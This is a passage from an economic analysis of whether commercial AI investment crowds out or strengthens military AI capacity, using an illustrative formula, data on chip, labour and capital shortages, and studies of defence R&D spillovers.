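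| Military share of output | φ = 0.5, χ = 5 | φ = 2, χ = 5 | φ = 5, χ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 8% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 12% | 0.2% | 1.2% | −1.1% |

None of these pairs is an estimate. Chakraborty chose 5 and 60 to give the curve a plausible hump, so the model isn't evidence that the best share is 3 per cent.

The threshold of 1 also depends on Chakraborty's assumption that military spending reduces consumption and investment in proportion. If it reduced only consumption, any φ above zero would raise growth at first. If it reduced only investment, φ would have to exceed 1/i, which is 5 when people invest a fifth of output.

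Chakraborty simulates a war in an economy resembling the American one by doubling the military share from 3.5 to 7 per cent and assuming that the war destroys an extra 1 per cent of capital each year. Growth falls from about 3.5 to 2.4 per cent. Nearly all of that fall comes from the assumed destruction, and doubling the military share lowers growth by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

The effect of military AI alone would be smaller still. The $74.2 billion that the Pentagon requested for drones and other autonomous systems is only about a quarter of 1 per cent of American output. The model also gives no value to security, which is the purpose of military spending. A country that expects an invasion may sensibly spend far more than the share that maximises growth.

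### An extra commercial dollar

Whether commercial investment makes the armed forces stronger or weaker is a narrower question. A simple formula, offered only as an illustration, separates the two effects:

M = D/p(C) + sC

M is military AI capacity, D is a year's defence spending on AI and C is a year's commercial spending, all in billions of dollars. p is the price of the inputs that both sectors use, such as engineers and chips. It starts at 1, and increases in C push it up. The conversion rate, s, is the military capacity gained per commercial dollar when armed forces rent or adapt what companies have built.

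An extra commercial dollar adds s to military capacity. It also raises p, so defence money buys less. If a 1 per cent increase in commercial spending raises the price by ε per cent, the net change in M is

s − εD/C

For an example, let C be 700, since Bego cites projections that spending on AI infrastructure could reach $700 billion in 2026. Let D be 20, slightly more than the Pentagon requested that year for autonomous systems and defences against drones. Values of 0.3 for ε and 0.02 for s are guesses. The armed forces then gain 2 cents from an extra commercial dollar and lose 0.3 × 20/700, or about 0.9 cents. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

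| Case | Gain (cents) | Loss (cents) | Net change (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.0 | 0.9 | +1.1 |
| Prices respond more (ε = 1) | 2.0 | 2.9 | −0.9 |
| Conversion is worse (s = 0.005) | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Defence spending is $74.2 billion | 2.0 | 3.2 | −1.2 |
| The dollar comes out of the defence budget | 2.0 | 100.9 | −98.9 |

Higher prices hurt a larger defence programme more. If Congress had given the Pentagon all $74.2 billion, the same commercial boom would have hurt military AI instead of helping it, although military capacity would still have been much higher.

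The last row shows that the effect on the armed forces depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. They gain about a cent if investors would have spent the dollar on blocks of flats, but lose almost a dollar if the government takes it from defence and gives it to a commercial laboratory. Most real cases are in between. If a fraction f of each commercial dollar comes at the expense of defence spending, the net change for the armed forces is s − εD/C − f, which in the original example turns negative once f is above 1.1 per cent.

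The formula also works for large changes. If commercial spending rises from $300 billion to $700 billion and ε stays at 0.3, input prices rise by 29 per cent. The armed forces gain $8 billion of capacity from conversion and lose $5.8 billion to higher prices, for a net gain of $2.2 billion. On these numbers, the first $65 billion or so of the increase reduces military capacity, because an extra dollar raises prices more when the commercial sector is smaller.

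Commercial investment can also help the armed forces later by enlarging the tax base, but the benefit depends on how much of the extra revenue the government spends on military AI. Suppose that a dollar of investment adds 10 cents a year to national output and the government collects a fifth of it, or 2 cents a year. If the government spent all of that on military AI, it would make up for the 0.9-cent loss in about five months. If it gave a seventh to defence, and the defence department spent 1 per cent of that share on AI, making up the loss would take about 300 years, far longer than the servers would last.

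### The crowding-out argument

Those who think that commercial investment starves military AI rely on four premises:

1. The inputs to AI are scarce, and suppliers can't quickly produce more.
2. Companies and armed forces need the same inputs.
3. Companies can outbid armed forces for them.
4. Armed forces have no adequate substitute.

If all of this is true, ε is large and defence money buys much less. Military capacity could still rise, because armed forces may gain more from using commercial products than they lose to higher prices. To show that the boom weakens the military, one also has to show that the conversion rate is low.

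The premise about outbidding is unusually weak in the United States, where the government can give defence orders priority. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, an order for an approved defence programme carries one of two ratings. The DLA, the Pentagon's supply agency, describes "DO" as the rating for general defence programmes and "DX" as the one for programmes of the highest national urgency. Suppliers must fill rated orders before ordinary ones, whatever the ordinary customer is willing to pay.

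A rating improves the Pentagon's place in the queue, but it does not make the goods cheap. It has no legal force over a factory in South Korea. The underlying law also excludes employment contracts, so the Pentagon cannot use a rating to hire an engineer away from Google.

### Engineers and skilled workers

The general pay scale for American civil servants stops a little below $200,000 a year, much less than leading AI companies pay many of their engineers, which supports the premise about outbidding. But government pay was below Silicon Valley's long before the current boom, so the gap doesn't show how much the boom has harmed the armed forces. Estimating that would require knowing how much more a defence contractor must offer the same engineer when commercial investment rises. If pay rose by 29 per cent, as in the example above, a budget that once covered 100 engineers would cover 78.

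The evidence from 2026 is mostly about other kinds of workers. *FT* (Shafirko, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times report for the Russian news site Vesti, includes a complaint from Eric Fanning, head of the Aerospace Industries Association, that data-centre construction is drawing in every available resource. The association represents American aircraft and weapons makers, which had combined revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2025, but Fanning says their small production runs give them little purchasing power. A supplier would usually rather make a million identical parts for a cloud company than a few hundred special ones for a missile.

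Fanning represents companies that are struggling to meet the Pentagon's demands for more munitions, and so has a reason to blame someone else. The industry was also under strain for reasons unrelated to AI. Air travel and military budgets were growing, and Boeing had a record backlog of more than 6,300 civilian aircraft. Data centres probably made an existing shortage worse, but the report doesn't show by how much.

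Other accounts also describe a shortage of skilled workers. *The Bottlenecks Behind the Defense Buildup* (Vidaurri, 2026) lists it among the main limits on how fast defence manufacturers can add capacity. NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Surge U.S. Arms Production Has a Huge Problem* suggests that arms makers may have to pay for training and offer factory workers the relocation bonuses that usually go to senior office staff.

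Data-centre builders are short of workers too. Dawn Childs, the head of the British operator Pure Data Centres, told Fortune (2025) that a lack of skilled construction workers was holding back expansion. Some workers are probably moving from weapons factories to data centres, but both sectors are also drawing on a workforce that was already too small.

### Chips and memory

Memory chips provide the clearest evidence of rising prices. *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026) reports that prices for DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer, rose by more than 50 per cent in one quarter of 2026 and had roughly quadrupled since the previous autumn. *Action Needed to Avoid Memory Loss*, by CGP, an association of companies that sell to the US government, puts the increase at over 500 per cent, which would be more than a sixfold rise. The two figures may cover different products or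 dates.

The commercial and defence sectors can compete for factory capacity even when they buy different chips. An AI data centre needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed next to the processor, while a military radio uses ordinary DRAM. Manufacturers can use much of the same factory capacity to make either kind. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* explains that South Korean and American chipmakers have shifted production towards HBM, leaving less ordinary DRAM for other buyers.

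The price rise is far steeper than the illustrative formula implies. If commercial spending rose from $300 billion to $700 billion and this alone caused memory prices to quadruple, ε for memory is about 1.6, not 0.3. That still would not reverse the result unless memory were a large part of what military AI programmes buy. If memory made up a tenth of their shared inputs and ε stayed at 0.3 for the rest, the overall ε would be about 0.43. An extra commercial dollar would then cost the armed forces 1.2 cents, still less than the 2 cents they gain.

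Memory is probably a small part of the cost of most weapons. If a $100,000 drone contains $500 worth of memory and the price of memory quadruples, the drone costs $101,500, which is an unwelcome but not serious increase. The same price rise would affect a server for running AI models on a military base much more.

Delay may be a bigger problem than price. In the formula, p is a price at which anyone can buy, but in a severe shortage suppliers choose their customers. CSIS reports that the hyperscalers receive priority access to HBM. A drone maker that can't get a $500 part can't deliver the $100,000 drone, and price indexes wouldn't measure that loss. CGP says the shortage affects federal contractors from equipment manufacturers to the resellers and integrators who supply government offices.

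Substitution is possible but awkward. Apple, Dell and HP were considering memory from ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese manufacturer, according to Akhter. American weapons makers could hardly do the same, since the Pentagon lists ChangXin as a Chinese military company. The weapons makers may be able to redesign some products to need less memory, but would then have to retest them.

### Electricity

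Armed forces need little electricity to run AI in the field, because a drone's software runs on the drone's battery. When they rent a commercial model, the company's data centre supplies the power and the rental price includes its cost. Competition for electricity matters more for weapons factories, which need a grid connection to operate. Vidaurri identifies both power supply and labour as limits on new defence production.

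Even the largest companies cannot always overcome this shortage by spending more. Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* reports that close to half of the American data centres planned for 2026 were likely to be delayed or cancelled, even though Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were forecast to spend more than $650 billion that year. Developers were short of transformers, batteries and switchgear (which controls and protects electrical circuits), and much of this equipment comes from China. The delays are good evidence that the inputs are scarce, but they count against the idea that technology companies can always buy what they need.

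Data centres and aircraft also compete for the capacity to make turbine parts. Many new data centres rely on gas turbines for power, and these contain high-temperature metal parts similar to those in jet engines. Business Report's *AI boom spins up demand for turbine makers* identifies Howmet as a manufacturer with growing sales in both markets. Such companies can raise prices because they have few competitors and long production times. The extra demand described in the article comes from airlines and power stations, but a supplier that makes military engine parts on the same equipment would have to fit those orders in too.

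### How quickly supply can expand

The main reply to the crowding-out argument is that high prices give suppliers a reason to expand. In the formula, ε should fall as new factories open and more people train. It could even become negative if mass production made the inputs cheaper than they would have been without the boom. This happened with the small cameras, motion sensors and batteries developed for smartphones, which helped make cheap drones possible.

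New factories take time to build, and one that opens in 2029 is little help to an armed force that needs drones next year. CGP calls new factories in the United States and allied countries the long-term solution to the memory shortage, but notes that they need capital and technical knowledge as well as time. Turbine-part makers need specialised equipment, skilled labour and scarce metals such as titanium and cobalt.

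Suppliers also hesitate to add capacity because earlier booms ended badly, and this prolongs the shortage. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns of future overcapacity in memory chips, and according to Business Report, overbuilding is the main risk for turbine-part makers. If a glut comes, manufacturers and their shareholders will bear most of the loss, while armed forces will be able to buy cheap chips. Crowding out through input prices is therefore most plausible over the next few years and much less plausible over a decade or more.

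### Venture capital

AI companies received 61 per cent of the world's venture capital in 2025, according to Bego. Some of these companies are defence companies, and the total available to investors isn't fixed, so AI's large share doesn't necessarily leave little for defence.

Investment in defence startups has grown during the AI boom. Garfinkle (2026), in *The defense tech boom has become a bubble*, gives figures from the data firm PitchBook for the first quarter of three successive years:

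| First quarter | Venture capital for defence technology |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $5.7 billion |
| 2025 | About $17 billion |
| 2026 | $19.8 billion |

Estimates of investment in defence startups vary widely, so the trend matters more than the amounts. Investment is clearly rising, so AI has not left these startups without money, though they might have received more without the AI boom. Investment nearly tripled in one year but grew by only about 16 per cent in the next, which is consistent with AI drawing investors away.

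People in the industry give a different explanation. PitchBook's Ali Javaheri told Garfinkle that battlefield AI and drones looked especially saturated. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril and a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, complained of "too much supply in venture capital", with funds bidding up prices to win deals. Early-stage defence startups were selling shares at valuations of 17 to 50 times their yearly revenue, and sometimes more. If these companies were short of capital, investors could demand lower prices.

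Some evidence nonetheless suggests that the two sectors compete for money. Bego reports that fears of an AI bubble have led investors to move into other sectors, including defence technology, so optimism about AI presumably keeps some money out of defence. In the illustrative formula, the rise in commercial spending from $300 billion to $700 billion produced a net gain of only $2.2 billion for the military. Defence startups were raising that much every ten days in early 2026, so the AI boom could cancel the gain by diverting a small share of their funding.

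Each dollar invested in commercial AI probably diverts little money from military AI. The biggest cloud companies pay for data centres out of earnings that would not otherwise have gone to drone makers. Crowding out is more direct when a venture fund chooses between a chatbot company and a drone company, but venture funds supply a small part of the $700 billion.

Commercial companies may also compete with defence startups for customers. Phenomenal World describes technology companies seeking Pentagon contracts because AI has not yet been profitable enough, and now competing directly with Lockheed Martin and Boeing. A startup with willing investors could still lose a contract to one of these technology companies. The armed forces would be no worse off if the larger company's product was as good.

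### If AI valuations fall

If investors lost confidence in AI, the same links between the sectors would operate in reverse. Bego cites a 2025 Deutsche Bank analysis that found AI companies would have to close a gap of about $800 billion by 2028 to recover their investments. Military sales are far too small to cover that gap.

Suppose commercial spending halved from $700 billion to $350 billion. With the earlier values of s and ε, input prices would fall by about 19 per cent. If defence spending stayed at $20 billion, military capacity would fall from 34 to 31.6, because the armed forces would lose more from having fewer commercial products to adapt than they gained from cheaper inputs. If defence spending also fell, to $15 billion, capacity would drop to 25.5. Raising defence spending to about $22 billion would prevent any fall. These figures probably exaggerate the damage from lower commercial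 spending, since existing models and data centres would not disappear.

A downturn in AI could increase or reduce investment in defence. Some investors would move their money from AI to defence, as Bego says they have begun to do. But a venture fund with heavy losses on AI companies may have nothing left to invest in drones, and investors may see a defence startup as just another AI company. Forecast International's *Is Dual-Use Tech Entering a High(er) Risk Period?* predicts that a downturn would shrink the pool of capital available to defence contractors. Startups that sell AI software seem more likely to lose funding than those with a factory and a signed order.

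High valuations make startups more vulnerable. A company with $20 million in yearly revenue that needs to raise $100 million has to sell 10 per cent of its shares if investors value it at 50 times revenue, or $1 billion including the new money. At 17 times revenue, or $340 million, it has to sell 29 per cent. If the new share price is below the one earlier investors paid (a "down round"), employees' share options may become worthless and the best engineers may leave.

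Many defence startups could not avoid this by funding themselves from sales. They depend on investors to fund them through the "valley of death", the years between a working prototype and large military orders. A startup usually gets through this period by becoming a "programme of record", with its own line in the Pentagon's budget. Even Shield AI, a drone company with military contracts and a valuation of $12.7 billion, had not reached that stage by July 2026, according to Garfinkle. Stephens warned that a startup could be spending millions of dollars a month without any production contracts.

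The outlook for those contracts worsened during 2026. The Pentagon's drone request stalled in Congress, and agencies on a stopgap budget generally can't start new programmes. If venture capital also dried up, some startups would fail even though their products worked and the armed forces wanted them. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, agreed in June that there was "a bit of a bubble" in defence technology and warned that cheap capital raises expectations beyond what companies can deliver.

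A bust would not necessarily leave the armed forces with worse technology. Established contractors could buy failed startups cheaply and hire their engineers. Nextgov's *The AI bubble in Defense* (2025) argues that contractors with less money for research would have to concentrate on specific military problems that commercial models handle badly. It cites a project that RTX BBN is carrying out for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which combines a language model with formal logic to interpret regulations. A language model alone writes fluently about the rules but can get them wrong.

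Governments might also take over some of the basic research that companies abandoned. American defence agencies funded such research in the 1950s, when they paid for Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an early neural network, because they wanted machines that could recognise targets. The United States is unlikely to do as much again, according to Nextgov, because its support for basic science has been weakening, but China, India or the Gulf states might step in instead. Forecast International reports that during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the Trump administration diverted $2.8 billion in unspent defence funds, some of it meant for research, to pay soldiers.

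## Spillovers between defence and commercial research

A spin-off is a technology that the military funded and civilians later used, while a spin-on is one that companies developed for civilian markets and armed forces later adopted. Neural networks have been both, since the military funded the Perceptron, an early neural network, and the Pentagon now pays to use commercial chatbots that run on its distant descendants.

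Early microchips are the usual example of a spin-off, although the military helped more by buying them than by paying for the research. Engineers at two American companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, invented the microchip in 1958 and 1959, largely with their employers' money. The first chips cost too much for most civilian products. The designers of the Minuteman II nuclear missile and the Apollo spacecraft bought them anyway, because they needed small, light guidance computers at almost any price. Manufacturers learned to make chips cheaply by filling these orders, and then sold them to makers of ordinary computers. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) lists jet engines, radar, GPS and the internet among the other civilian successes that people credit to military research.

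Language models are a current example of a spin-on. Companies trained them hoping to sell them to offices and households, and armed forces became customers later. This saves the armed forces most of the cost of invention, but they get a product designed for other users. They also have less influence over the next version than they had over microchips in 1962, when they were among the few customers.

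### The military's share of research

Sargent and Gallo (2021), in *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, a report for the US Congress, trace how far the Pentagon's position in research and development (R&D) has changed:

| Share of R&D spending | 1960 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, as a share of the world | 69% | 30% |
| Federal government, as a share of the United States | 65% | 21% |
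| Defence, as a share of the federal government | 81% | 49% |
| US defence, as a share of the world | 36% | 3.1% |

The fourth row is the product of the first three. The product of the second and third rows is the share of American R&D that defence funded, which was about 53 per cent in 1960 and about 10 per cent in 2019.

The Pentagon's share fell mostly because others spent more. Federal R&D funding more than doubled after inflation over the period, but American business funding grew to more than 15 times its 1960 level, and spending in other countries also grew quickly. A small part of the fall occurred because the official definition of federal R&D has excluded some late-stage development since fiscal 2017.

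More recent figures show the same pattern. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the US government's science statistics agency, NCSES, estimates that business paid for about 75 per cent of American R&D in 2024 and the federal government for about 19 per cent. Federal money for research inside companies, a direct route to spin-offs, fell from $54 billion in 1987 to $28 billion in 2024, in 2017 dollars. The federal figures cover all agencies, not only defence.

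Large civilian markets explain much of the reversal. A company that sells processors to hundreds of millions of people can spend part of its revenue on designing new ones, and its competitors have to do the same. A company that makes a missile has few customers, and they may not order a new design for decades. Sargent and Gallo name AI, processors, robotics and software as fields important to modern armed forces in which commercial demand drives development. Spin-offs have not ended, however. War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is still the dominant funder of engineering research.

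### Crowding in

Crowding in happens when spending in one sector causes additional spending in another. Defence research could crowd in private research in several ways. A company that builds a laboratory for a military project can also use it for civilian ones, so some civilian projects become worth doing. Other companies in the industry may learn from the results. A government contract may also help a company that can't borrow enough to pay for its own research. But if the supply of scientists is fixed, the government can hire more of them only by taking them from companies, which crowds out private research.

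In a 2025 journal article, Moretti and colleagues measured which effect is larger. They used data on 26 industries in 26 rich countries from 1987 to 2009, and on French companies from 1980 to 2015. In both datasets, they compared privately funded research with the government funding the same industry or company received a year earlier.

A simple comparison could mislead because governments choose which industries to fund. They may support thriving industries, which would have increased their own research anyway, or struggling ones, which would have cut it. Moretti and colleagues therefore used only the part of government funding that they could predict from the country's total defence research budget. That total depends largely on wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government, which have little to do with a particular industry's prospects.

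Suppose aerospace usually gets 40 per cent of defence research money and textiles get 0.1 per cent. If a war raises the total by $1 billion, predicted funding rises by $400 million in aerospace and $1 million in textiles. If private research then grows faster in aerospace, after allowing for trends that affect aerospace in every country, the military money is the likely cause. A government might still favour an industry for economic reasons by giving it a larger share of the defence budget. To reduce this problem, Moretti and colleagues replaced each country's own shares with an average of American and French shares, weighted by how closely the country's patents resembled those of the United States and France.

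Moretti and colleagues found that 10 per cent more government-funded research led to 5 or 6 per cent more privately funded research. The return per government dollar therefore depends on how much the government and companies already spend. In an industry where each spends $100 million, an extra $10 million from the government would bring in about $5 million of private money. If companies were spending $1 billion and the government still $100 million, the same $10 million would bring in over $50 million, which is hard to believe. The estimate is more plausible for industries that depend heavily on government money. Moretti and colleagues calculate that $3.0 billion of defence research in American aerospace in 2002 led to $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents per dollar.

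They also estimate that without any defence research, American companies would spend $85 billion a year less on their own research. That figure is much less reliable, because no country in the data made a change anywhere near as large as abolishing the American defence research budget.

One objection to the method is that war also leads companies to expect weapons orders, and they may do more research to win them. Moretti and colleagues tested this by allowing for later output and for military spending other than research, and concluded that expected orders were not a major source of error. They also found effects across borders. For example, when the US government funded more chemical research, private chemical research also increased in Germany.

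### Long delays

Moretti and colleagues' main estimate covers only the following year. *The impact of public defence R&D spending on private R&D spending* (Kraemer, Tomasone and Calo, 2026), a brief for the European economics forum SUERF, tracks the effects over ten years. It uses data on 17 countries from 1981 to 2022 and estimates the response of private R&D spending separately for each year after an increase in public defence research.

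The increase in public money showed no clear effect on private research for the first few years. The effect then grew, and peaked around the ninth year. In the 12 EU countries in the sample, the total increase in private research was almost twice the original increase in public money. Patent applications also rose, by somewhat over 0.5 per cent after three years and nearly 1 per cent after ten.

The effect was stronger and lasted longer in "innovation leaders", including Germany, France, Japan and South Korea, than in "moderate innovators" such as Italy, Spain and Greece. Kraemer and colleagues warn that the gap between the groups might widen if all countries increased defence research together. However, they sorted the countries using a 2024 innovation ranking, which came after most of the events in the data. A country that had benefited from its defence research in the 1990s was therefore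 more likely to count as a leader, which could account for part of the difference.

The size of the modelled increase, 1 per cent of national output, is another reason for caution. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and Other OECD Countries' Government Expenditures on Defense R&D* puts actual spending in 2017 at 0.285 per cent of output in the United States, 0.048 per cent in France and 0.035 per cent in Germany. For France, the modelled increase is about 20 times what the government spent on defence research that year. If the effects are proportional, the results can be scaled down for smaller increases, but the data could not show whether an increase this large would run into a shortage of scientists.

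The sample also leaves out the United States, which spends the most. Moretti and colleagues built a prediction to separate military causes from economic ones. Kraemer and colleagues instead mostly assume that defence research budgets don't respond to economic conditions, though they concede that this assumption may need more work.

### Weak evidence for productivity

More private research does not necessarily make an economy more productive. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) looked for an effect of government research spending on productivity, meaning the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. They reviewed the history of every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five American agencies, including the Pentagon, NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They then selected the changes that did not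 seem to be responses to the economy and followed the results for 15 years.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found that when Congress voted enough money for civilian research to raise the government's accumulated stock of R&D by 1 per cent, productivity was about 0.2 per cent higher 8 to 15 years later. They estimate the return on this spending at 140 to 210 per cent. For defence research, they found that productivity rose somewhat between the second and eighth years, but they found no lasting gain.

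Military research may spill over less than civilian research for two reasons. The military keeps much of its research secret, so fewer civilian companies can build on it. Defence money also goes mostly to development, such as turning a design into a working weapon, while civilian budgets pay for more basic research, which others can use in more ways. A third possibility is that military technology takes longer than 15 years to reach the civilian economy.

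The estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of defence research on productivity. In one version of the analysis, a 1 per cent increase in the stock of government R&D raises productivity by 0.10 per cent if the increase is civilian, and lowers it by 0.01 per cent if it is military. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the military figure runs from −0.22 to 0.39, so defence research could lower productivity, or raise it several times as much as civilian research does.

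This helps to explain the apparent disagreement with Moretti and colleagues, who found that defence research does raise productivity. They calculate that when American defence research grew by a third after the attacks of 11 September 2001, productivity growth rose by only 0.005 percentage points a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens' method could easily miss an effect that small.

The two studies also have similar results for private research over the first few years. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that for every dollar added to the stock of defence R&D, the stock of private R&D rises by up to 85 cents after about five years. This is close to the 64 cents per dollar of spending in aerospace. The effect then reverses, and private R&D ends up as much as 88 cents lower than it would otherwise have been. Kraemer and colleagues, by contrast, find the largest increase in the ninth year.

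Differences between the countries may explain this conflict. American defence research has gone through booms and cuts, and Fieldhouse and Mertens find that an increase in defence research spending partly reverses later. Companies may therefore be reacting to the cut as well as to the increase. Research money may also not explain all of the 85 cents. When Congress raised defence research budgets, it also bought more weapons, and the stock of military equipment rose by up to $1.88 for each dollar of defence R&D.

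National figures can also capture losses that comparisons between industries miss. If an aerospace company uses a defence contract to hire engineers from a carmaker, aerospace research rises and car research falls. A comparison between the two industries would make the contract look like a success, even though the country had no more engineers than before. Moretti and colleagues' estimate is therefore better evidence of how defence money affects the industry that receives it than of how it affects the country as a whole.

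### Open and narrow calls for proposals

Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied a US Air Force programme that funds research at small companies. They measured civilian outcomes and also whether the armed forces went on to buy anything from the companies. The Air Force had traditionally asked for specific things, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added "open" competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. The narrow, or "conventional", competitions continued alongside them.

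The reform was a response to a decline among established suppliers. Howell and colleagues found that the largest American defence contractors had merged into fewer companies and become less innovative than the rest of the private sector, while their profits grew. In the small-business programme, some companies kept winning research awards without selling much to anyone else.

Companies that win awards may be better than those that lose, so comparing all winners with all losers could exaggerate the benefit of an award. Howell and colleagues instead used a regression discontinuity design, comparing companies just above and just below the cutoff for winning. In both programmes, three officials scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined how many companies won. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser were therefore likely to be very similar, and no single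 official could easily decide which of them got the money. If the narrow winners later do much better than the narrow losers, the award is probably the reason.

The main sample contained 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Howell and colleagues tracked them until early 2023 and estimated how much winning changed the probability of each outcome:

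| Later outcome | Open award | Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract outside the programme | 11.4 points higher | No clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | About 12 points higher | No clear effect |
| At least one patent | 8.9 points higher | Possibly lower |
| More awards from small-business research programmes | No clear effect | Probably higher |

About one in six companies in the sample got a Pentagon contract outside the programme, so an increase of 11.4 percentage points is large. The initial open awards were only about $50,000 each, compared with $150,000 for conventional ones. Dividing $50,000 by 0.114 gives a cost of about $440,000 for each additional company that sold to the Pentagon. That estimate is too low, because many winners received a second award, which averaged about $830,000.

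Open calls attracted younger and smaller companies, more of them in places such as Silicon Valley. Three tests suggest that this was not the whole reason for the calls' success. The results hardly changed when Howell and colleagues accounted for each company's age, size and technology. Among companies that had previously applied to the conventional programme, winning an open award still raised the probability of a Pentagon contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the conventional programme, winners in the less specific competitions later produced more and better patents than winners in the most specific ones.

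Open calls seem to work because companies know things about their products that the Air Force doesn't. An officer who has never heard of a technology can't write a specification for it. Under an open call, a company with a civilian product can look for a military use, and an award helps it show investors that a very large customer is interested. By contrast, a company that develops a replacement for silver paint on military aircraft may have only one customer, and its best prospect may be another research award.

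In the larger sample that included repeat applicants, an open award raised a company's chance of a Pentagon contract by 9.4 percentage points. The increase was 16.4 points when Howell and colleagues excluded companies known to be in aerospace and defence. This result bears directly on spin-on, because the Air Force seems to have gained most from companies whose main business was outside those sectors. Howell and colleagues could identify the industry of only about half the companies, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

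Some companies that won open awards later won much larger contracts. Anduril's first contract with the US government was an open award in 2019. By the end of 2023 the company had at least $756 million in contracts from the Air Force, the Navy and Special Operations Command, and in 2024 the Air Force chose it as one of two companies to build the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Anduril might well have succeeded without the award, since it already had venture capital and was building military products from the start. The comparison around the cutoff is better evidence of the awards' effect than any single company's history.

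The study's estimates are imprecise and apply most directly to companies near the cutoff. Howell and colleagues treat a later contract as evidence that the military adopted something from the company. But the contract did not have to be for the technology in the original proposal, and signing it is only an early step towards a unit using the product. The awards were also tiny by AI standards, and a call that attracts a startup with $50,000 may have no effect on a company that spends billions of dollars a year.

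Congress was persuaded all the same. In 2022 it required every part of the Pentagon with a small-business research programme to hold open competitions.

### Chinese police contracts

Government contracts can also give companies data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. These companies need huge numbers of images of faces from different angles, which the Chinese police collect through networks of street cameras. A company that wins a police contract often gets access to the video, and can use software trained on it in products for shops or offices.

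A contract can also reduce a company's commercial work, because engineers who write software for the police have less time for other customers. Suppose that access to police video allows a company to develop three extra commercial products, and that better data tools add another half. If the engineers on the police work would otherwise have produced one and a half commercial products, the company still gains two. With much less video or much more demanding police work, the contract would reduce its commercial output.

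To isolate the effect of the data, Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts in areas with many high-resolution cameras with those in areas with few. Both bring money, reputation and political connections, but contracts in areas with many cameras bring much more video. The researchers counted new software in the government's product register and used machine learning to sort it into commercial and government products.

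Companies with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products over three years than companies with data-poor contracts. They also released more government software, so they did not increase their commercial output by doing less for the police. Before the contracts, the two groups released software at similar rates, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because police in areas with many cameras picked faster-growing companies.

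The study counts products, not their quality or sales, so the two extra products could be important or trivial. It also compares data-rich contracts with data-poor ones, so it doesn't measure the effect of having a contract at all. The contracts were for police work, and armed forces may be less willing to let a company reuse their data. But a similar effect is possible wherever a government has data that companies can't get elsewhere, such as recordings from drones in combat.

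### What private money does for the military

These studies measure the effects of government money, mostly on private companies. Howell and colleagues include a military outcome, but they compare companies that won a government award with companies that didn't, rather than companies with different amounts of private investment. None estimates the conversion rate from commercial investment to military capacity.

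Evidence that defence spending crowds in private research doesn't show that commercial spending would do the same for military AI, because the two sectors are so different in size. In the earlier example, defence spending on AI was $20 billion and commercial spending was $700 billion. A 10 per cent rise would add $2 billion to defence spending, too little to have much effect on what technology companies pay for engineers and chips, but it would add $70 billion to commercial spending, three and a half times the whole defence total. Defence money could therefore crowd in private research while private money crowded out military AI. The evidence of crowding in suggests that the supply of researchers isn't completely fixed, but it doesn't show how far prices would rise in a much larger commercial boom.

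The reasons for crowding in are more useful than the estimates, because some should apply in both directions. If a company can use a laboratory or a trained model for both military and civilian customers, it doesn't matter which paid for it first. Secrecy should be less of an obstacle to spin-on than to spin-off, because companies want to sell what they develop, while armed forces often want to hide it. A commercial product is already on the market, although suppliers may still refuse military work and armed forces may be slow to buy.

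Howell and colleagues' results also suggest that the conversion rate, s in the illustrative formula, depends partly on how armed forces buy, which is a policy choice. The Air Force ran both kinds of competition at the same time, with the same scoring system, and only the open awards led to more military contracts. Two countries with equally strong technology companies could therefore get very different amounts of military capacity from them.

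Crowding in adds little to military AI if the conversion rate is low. Suppose an extra dollar of defence research brings in 64 cents of private research, as in the aerospace estimate. At the earlier guess of 2 cents of military capacity per commercial dollar, those 64 cents would add only about 1.3 cents of capacity. A government that wants stronger armed forces would have to justify the original dollar mainly by what it buys directly. The private research would add more if research converted into military capacity more readily than commercial spending in general, much of which pays for data centres.

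Fieldhouse and Mertens provide some evidence on government-funded civilian research. When Congress increased civilian research budgets, the stock of defence R&D fell by up to 34 cents per dollar after 15 years in one of their calculations, but changed little in another. The stock of military buildings and equipment also declined. These declines seem to reflect competition within the federal budget, so they are weak evidence about private investors, whose money does not come from the Pentagon.

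A direct test could reverse Moretti and colleagues' method by starting with a sudden change in commercial investment that had nothing to do with defence, such as the fall in technology shares in 2000. Researchers would also need to know how much each military programme had relied on commercial products beforehand. If the programmes that relied on them most then fell behind the others, researchers could estimate the conversion rate from the difference. The hardest part would be determining which programmes had fallen behind. Researchers would probably have to count contracts, as Howell and colleagues did, or find units willing to report which products they actually use.

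## Turning commercial AI into military capacity

Those who think that commercial investment strengthens the military rely on four premises:

1. Commercial AI suits military tasks.
2. Armed forces can obtain it.
3. They can absorb it, which means buying it, integrating it and using it.
4. Using it improves their performance in war.

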